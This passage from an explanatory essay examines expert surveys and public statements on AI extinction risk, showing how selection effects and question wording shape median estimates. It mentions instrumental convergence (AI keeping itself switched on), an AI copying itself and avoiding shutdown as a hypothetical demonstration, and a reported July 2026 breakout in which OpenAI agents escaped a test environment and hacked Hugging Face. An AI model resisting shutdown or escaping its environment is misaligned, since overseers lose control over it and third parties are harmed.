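Of the 27 respondents who named an employer, 5 worked at MIRI. Excluding those 5 and everyone who didn't name an employer lowers the median only from 30% to 26%, so MIRI staff alone don't explain the high result.

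The median of 10% in the other survey from around the same time is harder to explain. Its question covered every kind of existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse, which should have made the answers higher than Bensinger's. However, its 75 respondents came from a wider range of organisations, and only one was known to work at MIRI. They also chose from a list of answers with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have suggested that low answers were normal. Bensinger's respondents could enter any number, and some knew from an online discussion that he thought the risk was high.

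Bensinger had earlier claimed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would put the chance of a similar outcome above 10%. In his survey, 11 of the 19 researchers from those organisations (58%) did. If someone who works in this small community can overestimate its members' concern by that much, journalists' impressions of the whole field deserve little weight.

The summit attendees were a still more select group, since the organisers invited people they considered leaders and important thinkers on existential risk. The lowest of the 59 answers that attendees let the organisers publish was 5%. In the 2023 survey of AI authors, 42% of respondents gave less than 5% to an extremely bad outcome. One critic objected that the organisers had favoured people who already shared a set of ideas, and an organiser agreed that this was fair for an event about existential risk.

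### Different groups or changed minds?

Participants in the 2022 tournament and experts on the 2026 panel both estimated the chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The tournament's AI experts put it at 12%. The panel's experts put it at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. Experts appear to have become less worried over those four years, while AI improved enormously.

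A more likely explanation is that the two teams recruited different kinds of experts. About 42% of the tournament's 80 experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, and 44% had worked more than 200 hours on existential risks in the previous year. The institute's panel is much broader. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report on the panel's answers in August and September 2025, lists 63 computer scientists, 57 industry professionals, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Most of these 277 experts are neither computer scientists nor industry professionals.

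The questions also differed, because the 2026 experts, unlike the 2022 experts, assumed a particular speed of AI progress. An expert's overall estimate averages their estimates for different speeds, weighted by how likely they think each speed is, so it would probably fall between the answers for slow and rapid progress.

A change in a panel's membership can hide a shift in opinion. In an invented example, a 2022 panel has 80 safety specialists, who all put the risk at 12%, and 20 economists, who all put it at 1%, so the mean is 9.8%. By 2026, every specialist says 15% and every economist says 2%, but the new panel has 20 specialists and 80 economists. The mean falls by more than half, to 4.6%, even though both groups have become more worried.

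The difference between the conference authors' 5% in 2023 and the summit's 25% in 2026 is almost no evidence of whether anyone changed their mind. Bensinger's 30% in 2021 would be a better baseline for the summit figure, because both groups consisted mainly of people who worked on these risks, but the people and the question were still different.

Asking the same people the same question twice avoids most of these problems, and the Forecasting Research Institute has begun to do this with its panel. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports new answers to a question about AI's effect on society by 2040 that the panel first answered in summer 2025. If the institute repeats its question about catastrophe in the same way, readers can see whether the estimates go up, provided the members who leave the panel don't hold unusual views.

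### How a list can fill up with worried people

People choose whether to sign a statement, so the signatories' estimates may differ from the field's even if they are all AI researchers. In another invented example, an organiser offers a statement about extinction risk to all 10,000 researchers in a field, and the more worried they are, the more likely they are to sign.

| Extinction estimate | Researchers | Share who sign | Signatories |
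|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,500 | 1% | 45 |
| 5% | 3,500 | 3% | 105 |
| 30% | 2,000 | 10% | 200 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3.5% | 350 |

The field's median estimate is 5%, and its mean is 8.2%. Of the 350 signatories, 200 say 30%, so the signatories' median is 30%. Their mean is about 19%, more than twice the field's. The organiser hasn't misled anyone, and every signatory was sincere.

Of the 2,000 researchers who put the risk at 30%, 1,800 didn't sign the statement, because they were too busy, disliked public statements or never opened the email. So not signing doesn't show that a researcher isn't worried.

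A reader can't tell how strong the selection was from the names on the list or their number. If the three groups had signed at rates of 2%, 4% and 6%, there would have been 90, 140 and 120 signatories, again 350 in total. The signatories' median would be 5%, the same as the field's, and their mean 12.5%.

Worried researchers were presumably more likely to sign the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, but nobody has measured how much more likely. The example shows that the statement and a survey median of 5% could both be accurate even if most signatories put the risk at 30%, but it can't show that most of them did.

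### The lecture audience at Harvard

Self-selection was probably strong in the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed in March 2026. About 180 people came to the talk, and 89 of them completed the survey both before and after it. Only eight of those 89 were faculty members or academic researchers, while 13 were retired.

Before the talk, 93% of them agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction. Kestin and Soares compare this with two polls that used the same sentence. In a July 2023 poll, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with it, and in a 2024 survey, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. A survey of people at Harvard could therefore have found about 40% or 93% agreement, depending on whether it asked the student body or the people at a lecture on the subject.

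There are other differences besides self-selection. Only four of the 89 were undergraduates, and AI had improved a good deal since 2024. Older people may also be more willing than students to agree with such a sentence. But if the choice to attend played no part, it would take a huge change in opinion to explain a gap of 53 percentage points.

The event lasted about an hour. Soares gave a 13-minute talk, then Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments before the audience asked questions. By the end, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment had moved up to the 60% to 80% range, and the mean had risen by about six percentage points to 56.9%, although 61% of people didn't change their answer.

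Those who had heard little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of these 15, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who described their knowledge as "expert level", none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to say much about experts, especially as they had rated themselves, but one possible explanation for the pattern is that learning about AI risk makes people more worried.

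### Does studying the risk make people more worried?

The high estimates of safety specialists deserve extra weight if studying AI risk makes people more worried about it, because less worried researchers may not have looked into the subject. But if people study AI risk because they already worry about it, the specialists' estimates mostly reflect who entered the field.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) argues mainly for the first explanation. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated how well they knew several ideas from AI safety and how much they agreed with nine statements.

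Many knew little about the ideas. For instance, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves switched on. People who knew more were also more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the others.

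Field concludes that some scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research, not from rejecting it. His results are consistent with this but support it only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion (the square of the correlation).

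About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, most of whom Field reached through a fellowship on AI safety. They would know the terms. They also agreed much less than the academics that people overstate catastrophic risks, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27. Including even ten such people can create part of a weak correlation between knowing the terms and worrying about the risks, whether or not the other hundred would worry more if they learned the terms. Field acknowledges that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond to the survey.

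The 2023 survey found a similar pattern among AI researchers. Those who had thought a lot about the subject gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or severe disempowerment, while those who had thought little about it gave 5%. Grace and colleagues mention both explanations and don't choose between them. The difference disappears on the survey's general question, where both groups gave a median probability of 5% for an extremely bad outcome.

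An experiment can separate the two explanations by choosing at random who learns about the risk. Field tried this on a small scale, giving each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about powerful technologies, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. Opinions barely moved, and the four texts had similar effects. However, only 87 people got far enough to answer afterwards, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Five minutes of reading is also a poor test of how months of study would change someone's opinion.

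The Harvard event had a larger effect on newcomers, but everyone heard the same speaker and there was no comparison group. Some people may have felt they ought to agree with him. Even if he persuaded them, that doesn't show they became better informed, since an equally good speaker with the opposite view might have lowered their estimates. Prior knowledge also had no clear relationship with estimates before the talk, which doesn't fit the idea that people who learn more always worry more. But because the audience chose to attend, that finding may not apply to researchers in general.

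There is better evidence that some people study the arguments closely and remain unconvinced. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project in which 22 people with opposing views tried to work out why they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The sceptics generally didn't find theoretical arguments persuasive, but they said real demonstrations of dangerous abilities, such as an AI system copying itself and avoiding shutdown, would change their minds.

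Unfamiliarity with the arguments can't explain such a disagreement, because these sceptics knew the case for worrying and wanted a different kind of evidence. Field may still be right about researchers who have never heard of instrumental convergence, and both explanations could be true of the same person. A slightly worried student might read about AI risk, become more worried, take a job in AI safety and spend years with colleagues who reinforce the concern. Comparing her with someone outside AI safety can't show how much of her final estimate came from what she learned.

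### The warnings of September 2026

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving his research job at Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Axios quotes both men in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

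Paul Christiano, who co-wrote an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive, supported the warning. Chivers (2026) quotes him in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Later that month, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high".

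The two statements of "at least 10%" are individual estimates, while the survey's 5% is a median, so comparing them doesn't show that people inside the companies are now at least twice as worried as AI authors were in 2023. In that survey, 47% of respondents to the question about AI advances gave extinction or severe disempowerment a chance of 10% or more. If a company had 1,000 researchers whose views exactly matched those respondents', about 470 of them could truthfully say "at least 10%". Two such statements from companies with hundreds or thousands of researchers would therefore not be surprising even if no one had changed their mind since 2023.

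But Hubinger's estimate is higher than it looks next to the survey results, because he was talking about everyone dying within ten years. The survey question with a deadline covered extinction or disempowerment within a hundred years, and 41% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. If the risk stayed at 10% in every decade that humanity survived, it would add up to about 65% over a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This isn't Hubinger's estimate for the century, since he may well expect most of the danger in the next decade. But he is clearly more worried than a respondent who answered 10% with no deadline.

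Coxon gave no probability, and Christiano's warning was about losing control, which people might survive. Christiano had also been worried for years. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper from March 2025, lists him at about 50%, using figures collected by the campaign group PauseAI. It also lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at roughly 10% to 25%. Hubinger and Nanda's estimates of more than 10% or at least 10% didn't go beyond what company leaders had said at least 18 months earlier.

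These warnings also reached the public in ways that favoured worried people. Nanda spoke in a video for a project by Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit. The Reuters report *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, published in The Jerusalem Post, describes the project as a way for people worried about AI to share their concerns directly with the public. A DeepMind researcher who put the risk at 0.1% would have had little reason to take part. The speakers did not come forward independently either, since Hubinger and Christiano were both responding to Coxon.

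The warnings may be sincere and still come from people with unusual views. The employees in the videos denied that their fears were marketing, and Coxon's decision to quit is hard to explain as advertising for the company he left.

More people might have spoken in September even if their estimates hadn't changed. In July, OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, which alarmed the public and gave journalists a reason to listen. More than a thousand employees had also signed *Pacing the Frontier* that month, so anyone who was worried knew that others were too.

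Some of them probably did change their minds after 2023. They saw from the inside both the sharp improvement in AI since late 2025 and the July breakout, the sort of demonstration that might move sceptics who want evidence from real systems. The survey is little help in measuring the change because it didn't report separate estimates for employees of frontier companies. Its industry respondents, whose median was 5%, could have worked for any firm that publishes AI research.

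Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and took part in the Palisade project, gave some support to both explanations. He told Reuters that "the risk is ramping up pretty fast", which suggests that his own estimate had risen. He also said it was up to him and the rest of the field "to be direct", which suggests that some researchers had been less than direct before. Determining how many of them had changed their minds and how many had only started to speak would require their private estimates from before September.
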